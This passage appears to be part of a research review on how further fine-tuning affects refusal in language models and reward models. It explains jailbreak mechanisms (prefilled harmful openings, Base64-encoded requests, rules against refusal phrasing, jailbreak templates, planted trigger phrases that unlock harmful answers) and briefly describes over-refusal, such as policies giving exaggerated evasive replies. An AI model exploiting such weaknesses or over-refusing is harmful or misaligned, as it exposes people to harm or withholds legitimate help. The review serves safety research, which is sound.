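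To test this, they changed the added instruction and kept the harmful requests the same. On 32 requests, telling GPT-4 to begin with an eager opening produced harmful answers 22% of the time, against 6% for a neutral greeting, a difference of only five requests. The contrast was clearer for rules against the usual refusal language, which succeeded on 25% of the requests, while the reversed rules (for example, inviting an apology) succeeded on none. With Claude v1.3, the rules against refusal language worked on 16% and the eager opening never worked, so the effect varies between models.

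If the theory is right, more training on instruction-following should make jailbreaks that add instructions to a harmful request more effective, and should affect plain harmful requests less. The same reasoning applies to a reward model, which has to combine instruction-following and refusal in one score. Wei and colleagues trained no models to test this, since they could query GPT-4 and Claude but not retrain them, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

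They also argue that larger models won't remove the conflict, because it lies in the training objective. InstructGPT's objective included a KL penalty and a term for predicting ordinary text, and both pull the policy back towards its behaviour before safety training. This argument is weaker for further fine-tuning, because the starting policy already refuses and a KL penalty for moving away from it protects refusal, at least on the training prompts.

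Wei and colleagues propose a second cause, mismatched generalization, in which a model learns to handle far more kinds of input than its safety training covers. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests written in Base64, a text encoding. GPT-4 understood them and gave harmful answers to 34% of them. Further training that teaches a model to follow new kinds of instructions, without safety examples of the same kinds, should therefore create new gaps in its safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for this from attacks that combine several techniques.

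Research on models' internal activity can help somewhat in distinguishing competing objectives from mismatched generalization. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) summarises studies in which models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, which would fit competing objectives. If the harmfulness signal were missing, mismatched generalization would be the more natural explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis but considers the reasons for jailbreaks insufficiently understood.

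### Refusal that depends on the first few tokens

A policy writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Safety training can make the product tiny by reducing the first factor alone. Say the first token has a probability of 1% and the rest follows 90% of the time, which gives 0.9%. If later training raises the first figure to 20%, the harmful answer's probability becomes 18%, though nothing has changed after the first token.

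Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, present evidence that real models are close to this extreme. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The base version of the model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

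One proposed explanation is that training rarely shows a model how to recover from a bad start. People don't write example answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a policy that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't trained to recover from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. Once a refusal is under way, even the base model can predict how it continues, so training on the later tokens changes the weights little. If the base model gives the next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions is at most a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. This theorem is useful only when the probability is close to 1. Lyu and colleagues treat probabilities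 of around 0.5 as high for ordinary text, and at that level the bound is too loose to imply that the gradient is concentrated on early tokens. Their measurements on two Llama models do show confidence rising sharply after the first few tokens, which supports a weaker form of the idea. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the same concentration arises in supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO.

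If refusal depends on the opening tokens, harmless fine-tuning could damage it simply by teaching the policy to start every answer with the task. Limiting changes to those tokens should then prevent much of the damage. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two finished policies on harmless tasks, once normally and once with a strong constraint on the first five tokens and a weak one afterwards. These are the attack success rates on plain harmful requests, which began at 1.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.8% for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT:

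| Training task | Llama, normal | Llama, constrained | Gemma, normal | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

On Llama, the constraint prevented most of the increase. It reduced performance slightly on summaries and queries, but lowered maths accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma hardly changed even without the constraint. Qi and colleagues found that both models' safety training was concentrated in the first few tokens, so shallowness alone can't explain why only Llama lost its refusals. The experiment is close to the fine-tuned policy design, although none of its tasks was general instruction-following and the harmful requests didn't use a jailbreak.

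Qi and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, training Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful start. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, but only from 36.5% to 18.4% when the attacker searched for a string to append to the request. Half of the added safety examples were ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement may come from extra safety training rather than from learning to return to a refusal.

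Later work suggests that shallowness depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, staged training suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. The staged models also resisted better when the opening of an answer was supplied for them. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess the request before it answers, and the trained model then differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment, rather than mainly in the first tokens.

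A model with a shallow refusal can also still detect harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), internal signals of harmfulness grew stronger as the model continued a harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues found that an answer can turn harmful even after a long refusal if a harmful fragment enters midway, so protecting the opening isn't enough. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the evidence as compatible with shallow alignment in selected models, but not as proof that later training leaves a model's core reasoning unchanged.

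Reward models do not generate opening tokens, so shallow refusal is no reason to expect further fine-tuning to raise their misranking rate.

### Jailbreaks as errors in the implied reward

The account of Xie and colleagues runs the formula for the best policy backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

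Any policy fine-tuned from a known starting model can therefore be read as the best policy for some reward, even if no reward model was involved. An answer that training made more likely has a high implied reward. For a harmless answer $y^+$ and a harmful answer $y^-$, Xie and colleagues define the reward gap, leaving out the factor $\beta$, as

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

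A negative gap means that the implied reward is higher for the harmful answer, which is the policy's version of a misranking. Xie and colleagues regard such errors as the main cause of jailbreaks and trace them to noisy preference labels and to prompts unlike those in the training data. Instruction-following training should therefore create new jailbreaks wherever it reverses the implied ranking, including on disguised prompts that the new data didn't cover.

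Their first test used five models, each with a deliberately planted trigger phrase that unlocks harmful answers. The reward gap was negative on about 20% of prompts without a trigger, about 40% with a trigger planted in a different model, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger. The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same model had written the harmful answers used in the comparison in response to its trigger, so they were bound to be likely when the trigger was present. In a second comparison, on Vicuna-13B, which has no planted triggers, the reward gap distinguished successful jailbreaks from failed ones better than the harmful answer's probability did. However, the researchers identified successes by keyword matching, the least reliable of the judging methods that Souly and colleagues examined.

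The gap measures change from the starting model, so a negative gap also doesn't necessarily mean a successful jailbreak. The policy that went from 5% to 28% compliance has a gap of −2 and still refuses most of the time. A policy that goes from 99.9% compliance to 90% has a gap of +4.7 but still answers nine in ten harmful requests. The gap therefore depends on which starting model is chosen. For studying further fine-tuning, the natural choice is the finished policy just before the new training, because the gap then shows what that training changed. Using the original base model would mix in the effect of the earlier safety training.

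Preference training can also make a model less likely to refuse, even as it ranks a refusal further above a harmful answer. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) show in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that losses like DPO's specify only the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, so the probabilities of both can rise or fall together. For example, if a particular refusal drops from 60% to 30% while the rejected harmful answer drops from 10% to 2%, the refusal goes from 6 times as likely as the harmful answer to 15 times as likely. But the share of all other answers grows from 30% to 68%, and the loss does not directly discourage harmful answers among them.

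## Experiments on reward models trained for helpfulness or for harmlessness

In theory, rewarding one behaviour weakens refusal whenever refusals earn less reward than complying answers. Researchers have measured this difference in reward by training reward models on helpfulness alone and checking how they rank answers to harmful requests. The difference is very large, but none of these experiments started from a finished reward model.

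### Anthropic's experiment with mixed data

The first such test came from Anthropic, which calls its reward models preference models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a language model for help with a task and chose the more helpful of two answers at each step. For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers tried to trick the model into harmful behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful answer, so the other answer counted as the better one in training.

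The team trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. It varied the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps and kept the total at about 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on only one set scored far below 50% on the other.

Scores this far below guessing mean that helpfulness training taught the reward models to prefer the more harmful answer. This makes sense given how the crowdworkers behaved. When a user wants something harmful, the answer that does more of what they asked is usually the more harmful one.

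The harmlessness test in this experiment is more like a jailbreak than most later tests are, because people were trying to trick the model. However, each pair has a more harmful answer and a less harmful one, and neither has to be a refusal.

Larger reward models handled a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data better. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness pairs from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a reward model first identifies the kind of conversation and then applies the matching standard, and that larger models do this more reliably. In a separate test consistent with this explanation, they applied a measure fitted only to helpfulness prompts to their largest model's internal activity, and could tell which of two prompts was the red-teaming one about 85% of the time.

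A reward model trained only on helpfulness may recognise a harmful request, but it has no comparison pairs from which to learn to judge responses for harmlessness. Adding even a small share of the missing data, whether on helpfulness or harmlessness, sharply raised average accuracy across the two test sets, especially in the larger models.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which Bai and colleagues call "relatively unique", doesn't extend to every skill. Large reward models trained on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation data together did as well on each as models trained on that type of data alone. This is mildly encouraging for instruction-following, because people can judge it, like summarisation, without considering harm. But the training data included harmlessness pairs throughout, whereas further fine-tuning on one dimension would usually leave them out.

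The preferences of these reward models also carried over to the policies. Policies trained with a helpfulness-only reward model were far easier to trick into giving harmful answers than policies trained with a mixed one. The KL penalty, with a weight of only 0.001, did little to prevent this, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

Some early policies had the opposite problem and gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team traced this to the harmlessness data. A reply like "I can't answer that" scores well on a harmful request and is easier to learn than being helpful. The data also contained little guidance on what a good reply to a harmful request looks like, because the crowdworkers had picked out the worse answer each time.

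### Fifty-four small reward models

Bai and colleagues plotted their accuracies as curves. The best source for exact figures on standard benchmarks is Tanwar and Atanasova, who used HH-RLHF, the public version of the same data. They count more than 500 publicly available reward models trained on it.

The researchers trained 54 reward models from six base models, three GPT-2 and three SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed versions of each base model, with three random seeds per version. Training updated all the weights over two passes through the data. They checked validation accuracy every 500 steps and kept the best checkpoint, so the results don't show how the rankings changed during training.

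These are the average accuracies on tests of refusal:

| Test | Better answer | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests (RewardBench) | Refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% | 50% |
| Offensive requests (RewardBench) | Refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% | 50% |
| Do-Not-Answer (RewardBench) | Refusal | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% | 50% |
| Harmful XSTest prompts | Refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% | 50% |
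| Harmful RM-Bench prompts | Refusal | 8.3% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 50% |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | Refusal | 11.1% | 69.7% | 33.4% | 25% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | Real reply | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% | 50% |
| Harmless RM-Bench prompts | Real reply | 91.7% | 11.6% | 57.8% | 50% |

On dangerous requests, the helpful-only models misranked 99.8% of pairs. Size didn't help, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model misranked all 100 pairs in all three runs. It is unclear from these figures whether the models rewarded harmful content or something that tends to come with it, such as length or detail, but the effect on a policy trained on these scores would be much the same.

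The mixed models are closer to what developers would use. They scored the refusal higher on 87.0% of offensive requests but only 41.6% of dangerous ones, which is worse than guessing, even though they were trained on all of the harmlessness data. This may be because dangerous requests often read like ordinary how-to questions, for which the helpfulness data favour a detailed answer.

Here size made a clear difference, at least in one family. These are the mixed SmolLM2 models:

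| Parameters | Refusal preferred on dangerous requests | Real reply preferred on harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 15.3% | 66.1% |
| 360 million | 35.7% | 67.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 69.0% | 68.1% |

The larger models ranked refusals higher on dangerous requests but not on harmless ones, so this is better judgement rather than a general shift towards refusal. The three GPT-2 models showed no such trend (37.7%, 47.3% and 44.3% on dangerous requests, from smallest to largest).

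The paper's main behavioural finding is that mixed training often makes reward models worse than training on one objective, but this effect also depends on model size. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, the smallest SmolLM2 model scored 64.4% after mixed training, against 70.3% and 70.6% for its single-objective versions. The largest scored 73.2%, against 74.5% and 73.8%. Together with the results from Anthropic's much larger models, this suggests that combining the objectives mostly hurts small models. Anthropic found that helpful-only training fails on harmful requests in large models as well.

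### How much the mixed models keep

To measure what gets lost in mixed training, Tanwar and Atanasova define a quantity called behavioural retention. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models rank correctly. Then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}.$$

This measure is the share of items that at least one specialised model got right and the mixed model also got right. It averaged 0.62 on the safety tests and 0.57 on the helpfulness tests, and ranged from 0.24 on adversarial instruction-following tests to 0.96 on one part of AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers conclude that mixed training preserves coarse behaviours, such as general helpfulness and simple refusal, but degrades subtler ones.

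The retention measure supports this conclusion less well than it appears to, because the paper doesn't report what a random scorer would retain. A random scorer's retention would be 0.50 on a test with two answers per prompt and 0.25 on a test with four. The averages combine both kinds of test, so they are hard to interpret.

On several refusal tests, retention also adds almost no information to the accuracy table. The harmless-only models get nearly every item right, so retention is measured on nearly the whole test and is close to the mixed model's accuracy. For dangerous requests, retention is 0.43 and the mixed model's accuracy is 0.42. For offensive requests, both are 0.87.

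Even when a mixed model ranked a pair correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the specialised models. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that their mixed reward models were slightly under-confident, while the helpful-only ones were well calibrated. Smaller margins are easier to reverse, so further training could damage a mixed reward model more easily than its accuracy suggests.

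### Does harmlessness training improve judgements of instruction-following?

Unexpectedly, the harmless-only models beat the helpful-only ones on several tests of instruction-following, particularly the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks helpful but doesn't do what the user asked. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers. If so, safety and careful instruction-following would support each other, and training for one might protect the other.

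A simpler explanation is that a reward model could do well on these tests just by preferring the answer that looks less helpful, because the tests' designers made the worse answer look better. Such a model would do badly on ordinary tests, where the answer that looks more helpful usually is more helpful. As a check, the last column below gives the score a model would get by reversing every ranking the helpful-only models made.

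| Test | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Helpful-only reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 87.4% | 17.8% | 12.6% |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95.6% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| MT-Bench Easy | 79.2% | 36.3% | 20.8% |
| LLMBar Natural | 61.4% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| LLMBar adversarial, neighbouring instructions | 23.5% | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| LLMBar adversarial, GPT-4 instructions | 22.8% | 64.7% | 77.2% |
| LLMBar adversarial, GPT-4 outputs | 40.7% | 63.7% | 59.3% |
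| LLMBar adversarial, written by hand | 20.7% | 65.5% | 79.3% |

In every row, the harmless-only models fall on the same side of 50% as the reversed ranking. The clearest example is AlpacaEval Easy, which compares answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from the far weaker Alpaca 7B. The harmless-only models preferred Alpaca's answer about 82% of the time. A reward model that had learned to read instructions carefully should prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and it should also do well on LLMBar Natural, which has the same purpose as the adversarial parts but no deliberately misleading answers. The harmless-only models scored 44.4% there, which is worse than guessing.

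Bai and colleagues' account of the harmlessness data would predict this preference. If brief, evasive replies are usually preferred in training, the reward model learns to favour them, and on an adversarial test the plainer answer happens to be correct.

The Precise IF part of RewardBench 2 is a better test, because how helpful an answer looks is less of a clue to whether it is correct. Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each prompt, such as avoiding the letter "u", and used a program to check which answers met it. They also checked by hand that meeting the constraint hadn't made the correct answer worse in other ways. The harmless-only models scored 26.3% and the helpful-only models 23.3%, while guessing scores 25%, as in the safety part. For a single model guessing on the 160 prompts, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so neither result can be distinguished from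 guessing.

The harmless-only models had a bigger advantage over the helpful-only models on two other parts of RewardBench 2, scoring 37.3% against 20.6% on staying on topic and 32.5% against 27.7% on factual accuracy. But for the largest model, SmolLM2 1.7B, the helpful-only version did better on both, scoring 41.7% against 30.9% on staying on topic and 35.7% against 33.8% on factual accuracy. The evidence for a general gain in robustness is therefore weak.

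The Precise IF result also implies that training on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF did not teach these models to recognise whether an answer follows an exact instruction. They learned something closer to a preference for answers that seem forthcoming. Their failure on harmful requests is strong evidence about broad helpfulness training, but narrower training, for example on pairs of answers that differ only in whether they meet a word limit, could have a different effect.

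### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict in the models' neurons. A neuron is one unit in a layer of the network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. For each objective, they averaged every neuron's activation over the data for that objective and selected the top 10%. They then set those neurons' activations to zero (ablation) and retested the reward model.

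In the harmless-only models, ablation lowered accuracy by 22 to 30 percentage points on the six refusal tests and raised it by 25 and 27 points on the two tests where a real reply is better. In the helpful-only models, ablation raised accuracy by 7 to 16 points on the refusal tests and lowered it by about 20 points on the other two. The authors interpret these results to mean that neurons for one objective promote the corresponding behaviour and suppress the opposite one.

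Another possible explanation is that ablation simply weakened the models' ability to tell answers apart, which would pull every result towards chance. All sixteen results moved that way. The harmless-only models went from 98.7% to 71.2% on harmful XSTest prompts and from 5.8% to 32.8% on harmless ones, and the helpful-only models went from 0.2% to 14.1% on dangerous requests. Scores also became more concentrated around zero after ablation, as one would expect from a weaker signal.

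Ablating randomly chosen neurons did less damage than ablating the selected ones, so the selected neurons matter to the scores. This comparison cannot show whether they suppress the other objective. The effect also varied between models, and GPT-2 Large hardly changed.

The experiments also tested whether the two objectives use the same neurons. The sets selected for the helpful-only and harmless-only models overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%, so the measured overlap was about 20 points above chance. The chance level is high because the selected neurons cluster in the later layers, where even random choices often coincide.

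In the mixed models, the researchers ablated the shared neurons and the neurons unique to each objective separately:

| Neurons ablated in the mixed models | Change on safety tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Unique to harmlessness | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Unique to helpfulness | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons matter far more than those unique to either set, though the groups may differ in size. If each set contains 10% of all neurons and the overlap is 50%, the shared group would be twice as large as either unique group and make up about 6.7% of all neurons, although the paper reports under 5%. Size alone seems unlikely to explain the whole difference on the safety tests, but a random group as large as the shared one would have made the comparison cleaner.

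A final experiment tested whether the shared neurons serve the same function for both objectives. The researchers copied activations (a technique called patching) from a helpful-only model into a mixed one, and separately from a harmless-only model into a mixed one. A test scored +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

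| Neurons patched | Safety tests | Random baseline | Helpfulness tests | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | +0.38 | −0.04 | +0.09 |
| Unique | +0.38 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

On the safety tests, patching in the shared neurons from the two sources tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions, while patching in random neurons tended to push it in the same direction. This is the paper's best evidence that the objectives compete for the same parts of the network, but it is an average over only eight tests, and the score for dangerous requests was exactly 0. On the helpfulness tests, the shared neurons behaved much like random ones.

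If refusal and helpfulness depend on the same neurons, further training on helpfulness could disturb refusal even when the new data contain no harmful requests. This would be a concrete example of the shared-weights problem from the theory. Tanwar and Atanasova's experiments make this effect plausible but don't test it directly.

### From new reward models to further training

Like Tanwar and Atanasova's models, Anthropic's models learned helpfulness and harmlessness from scratch, although Anthropic's had first gone through a round of general preference training. These results can't show whether a finished reward model's existing preference for refusals would survive a short run of helpfulness training or disappear quickly, but they do indicate which way broad helpfulness data pushes that preference.

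Both studies also rely on data that Anthropic collected with one set of instructions, which asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful answer. Bai and colleagues suggested that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict less if people instead chose the best possible reply to a harmful request. Tanwar and Atanasova's figures come from benchmark prompts that are mostly plain harmful requests. A reward model that ranks the answers to 99.8% of those requests wrongly can hardly do worse on a jailbreak, but the harmless-only and mixed models might lose much of their accuracy once the request is disguised.

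As of October 2026, there appears to be no published reward model trained on instruction-following pairs whose developers also report safety scores. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes reward models with similar training, built on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They learned from 14,058 examples, each combining an answer with a constraint it should meet. Human labels gave no significant improvement over automatically generated ones. Because these models judge an answer against a constraint, a refusal that ignores the constraint should score badly whatever the request was. Running them on a set of refusal tests would take little work and would provide some of the missing safety scores.

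Such a study would also have to confirm that the reward model had become better at judging instructions, which the HH-RLHF models never did. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) could be used to measure this. It has 842 instructions, some given over several turns or in a system prompt, with several ranked answers to each.

A reward that measures only instruction-following can favor answers that comply with harmful requests. The clearest example is the method in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), which needs no preference data. A small model reads an answer and predicts the instruction that produced it. The closer the prediction is to the real instruction, the higher the reward. The paper warns that the method isn't directly applicable where the right response is a refusal. On a harmful request, a close match means the answer complied, so developers would have to reverse the reward. This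 conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful requests comes from the definition of the reward, not from noisy labels or unusual training data.

Other recent experiments change the safety data instead. *SAFER* (2025) describes reward models built on Llama 3.2 and trained on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. The researchers altered some of the pairs, trained new reward models on the modified data, and measured safety and chat accuracy. This can show how sensitive refusal rankings are to errors in safety data, but not how training on other data affects those rankings.

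In *ARES* (2026), adding adversarial safety data to a reward model's training raised its accuracy on Do-Not-Answer from 78.7% to 94.8% (from 107 to 129 of the 136 prompts), while chat and reasoning accuracy changed by less than half a point. The Do-Not-Answer prompts are plain harmful questions, although the paper calls them adversarial, so the gain is only weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks. It does show that safety training can improve refusal rankings with little loss of other abilities, at least on these benchmarks. The reverse experiment would add instruction-following data to a reward model that already does well on Do-Not-Answer and check whether its accuracy there falls.

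## Audits of released reward models

Anyone can download a released reward model and score answers with it, which costs far less than training one. Most audits compare finished models with each other. One compares a reward model with its predecessor, and as of October 2026 it appears to be the closest published work to a before-and-after test of a reward model.

### A reward model and its predecessor

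In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied two 435-million-parameter reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. OpenAssistant trained the earlier model on three datasets covering web-based question answering, summarisation and synthetic instructions, and the later one on the same three plus HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

The researchers scored all 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF with both models. The earlier model agreed with the human choice on 57% of pairs and the later one on 74%. Since the later model had trained on these same pairs, the 74% measures how well it fits its own training data, and it still disagreed with people on 26% of them. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers as helpful or harmless, and checked how often those labels favoured the same answer as the human did:

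| Earlier model | Later model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

The last row is the most relevant here. About one pair in twelve went from right to wrong, or roughly one in seven of the pairs the earlier model had ranked correctly. Someone who saw only the rise from 57% to 74% would miss these reversals.

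It's less clear that the reversals are real damage. On the reversed pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's preference matched the human choice only about half the time, so many of those human labels may be unreliable. GPT-4 Turbo also rated neither answer better in 73% of all pairs, so the agreement rates in the table can only cover the other 27%. When two answers are that similar, a small change in scores is enough to flip the ranking.

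To find out what each model rewards, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark every text for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and refusal. They then fitted a regression to the scores:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and the constant $\alpha_i$ for each pair absorbs the effect of the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, called the feature imprint, is the number of points a text gains from having the feature when its other features stay the same.

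The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the earlier model and +2.09 in the later one, on scales that both span about 14 points. The earlier model had therefore learned a mild preference for harmful text from data that wasn't about safety. This fits the results for reward models trained only on helpfulness, which showed a much stronger preference. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

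The later model also rewards refusals more than the earlier one did, and its errors partly reflect this. Its scores disagreed with human judgments more often when people had rejected a harmless answer, and the paper reports a similar pattern for refusals. Such errors lead to over-refusal rather than jailbreaks.

One of the paper's measures of change is hard to interpret. It plots a pair's two scores as a point and takes the angle at the origin between the earlier point and the later one. But only the margin between the two scores affects the ranking. If the scores go from 1 and 0.5 to 3 and 2.5, the margin is still 0.5, yet the angle is 13 degrees. The change in the margin would have been a better measure.

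To test robustness, the researchers took a random 1% of the pairs and used Mistral 7B, a small language model, to change the tone of the answers while keeping their meaning. The later model's agreement with people dropped from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positivity had a statistically significant effect on whether a correctly ranked pair flipped. The odds of a flip rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. This could matter for jailbreaks because a refusal often sounds less positive than a cheerful harmful answer, but the effect is small and the test didn't look at refusals separately.

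SEAL differs from the ideal experiment in several ways. The paper doesn't establish that OpenAssistant continued training from the earlier model's weights, so the two models could be separate runs on different data. The added data included safety comparisons, whereas the title question is about adding something else to a model that already ranks refusals well. SEAL also has no checkpoints between the two models. HH-RLHF contains people's attempts to trick a model but no jailbreak templates, and the headline agreement rates combine these conversations with ordinary requests for help. The study does show that an average improvement can come with thousands of new errors (8% of the pairs, or about 13,000).

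### Do helpful reward models rank harmful answers higher?

If training for helpfulness damages judgements of harm, the reward models that judge helpfulness best might judge harm worst. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models on both. Its harmlessness test has 1,021 harmful prompts, mostly from real conversations with a chatbot. GPT-4 rated the candidate answers. Each model had to pick the better of two answers or, in a harder best-of-N version, rank the best answer above several worse ones.

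The researchers ranked ten leading reward models separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two rankings correlated at −0.57. They conclude that it is hard for a reward model to be competitive at both.

This is weak evidence. With ten models, a rank correlation has to be beyond about ±0.65 to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The result also depends on which scores and which models go into it. The −0.57 matches the ten models' best-of-N scores. Recalculating from the paper's published scores gives a different picture:

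| Models | Scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten | Best-of-N | −0.57 |
| The same ten | Pairs | +0.35 |
| All 19 | Average of both | +0.67 |

Across the whole set, models that judge helpfulness better also judge harm better, probably because stronger models are better at both.

Looking only at leading models can make two skills appear to trade off when they don't. Suppose skill at judging helpfulness and skill at judging harm were unrelated. A model that was mediocre at one would make the top group only if it was excellent at the other, so the two skills would be negatively correlated within that group.

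Seven of the ten models are language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that read the answers and name the better one, rather than reward models in the usual sense. Zhou and colleagues note that these models sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies. This lowers their harmlessness score for a reason unrelated to their preferences. Among the eight models in the full set that output a score, the correlation is close to zero (about +0.1).

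Even a strong correlation across models couldn't show the effects of training. Eurus-RM-7B, which its developers trained for hard reasoning tasks, picked the better answer in 81.8% of helpfulness pairs and 69.3% of harmlessness pairs. Starling-RM-34B did so in 77.4% and 79.5%, respectively. The reasoning data may have made Eurus worse at judging harm, but Starling is also nearly five times as large and learned from different preferences. Isolating the effect of the reasoning data would require testing Eurus before and after that training.

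A reward model can also get a low harmlessness score in RMB without preferring harmful answers. In some pairs both answers are safe and the one that offers more guidance wins, so a model that always prefers the blunter refusal loses points. This makes the benchmark a better test of judgement than one that only compares refusal with compliance, but a less direct measure of vulnerability to jailbreaks. Scores also vary a lot between topics. In scenarios about sex, some models were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than guessing, while all of them were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

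### Rewording the same answers

A reward model whose rankings depend on wording is likely to be vulnerable to jailbreak prompts.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 alterations to the prompts and answers in RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, extra punctuation, and translation into another language and back. None of these changes should affect which answer is better. Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy, and in many cases they did worse than random guessing. The top-ranked of the seven models that output a score lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

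One alteration places the harmful requests inside widely shared jailbreak templates to test whether the reward model still prefers the refusal. The standard benchmarks lack this test for misranking. Because the test uses finished models, it measures how vulnerable they are but does not show whether some stage of training caused the vulnerability.

The same paper includes a training experiment that comes closer to the title question. The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings of open-ended conversations. In one version, they added a penalty for scoring an answer $y$ differently from its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$:

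$$\text{loss} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$, the weight of the penalty, was 10. In another version, they simply added the paraphrases as extra training examples. These are the results on RewardBench's safety section:

| Training | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, altered text | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
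|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Paraphrases as extra examples | 79.8% | 72.6% | 2.4 points |
| Penalty for inconsistent scores | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 points |

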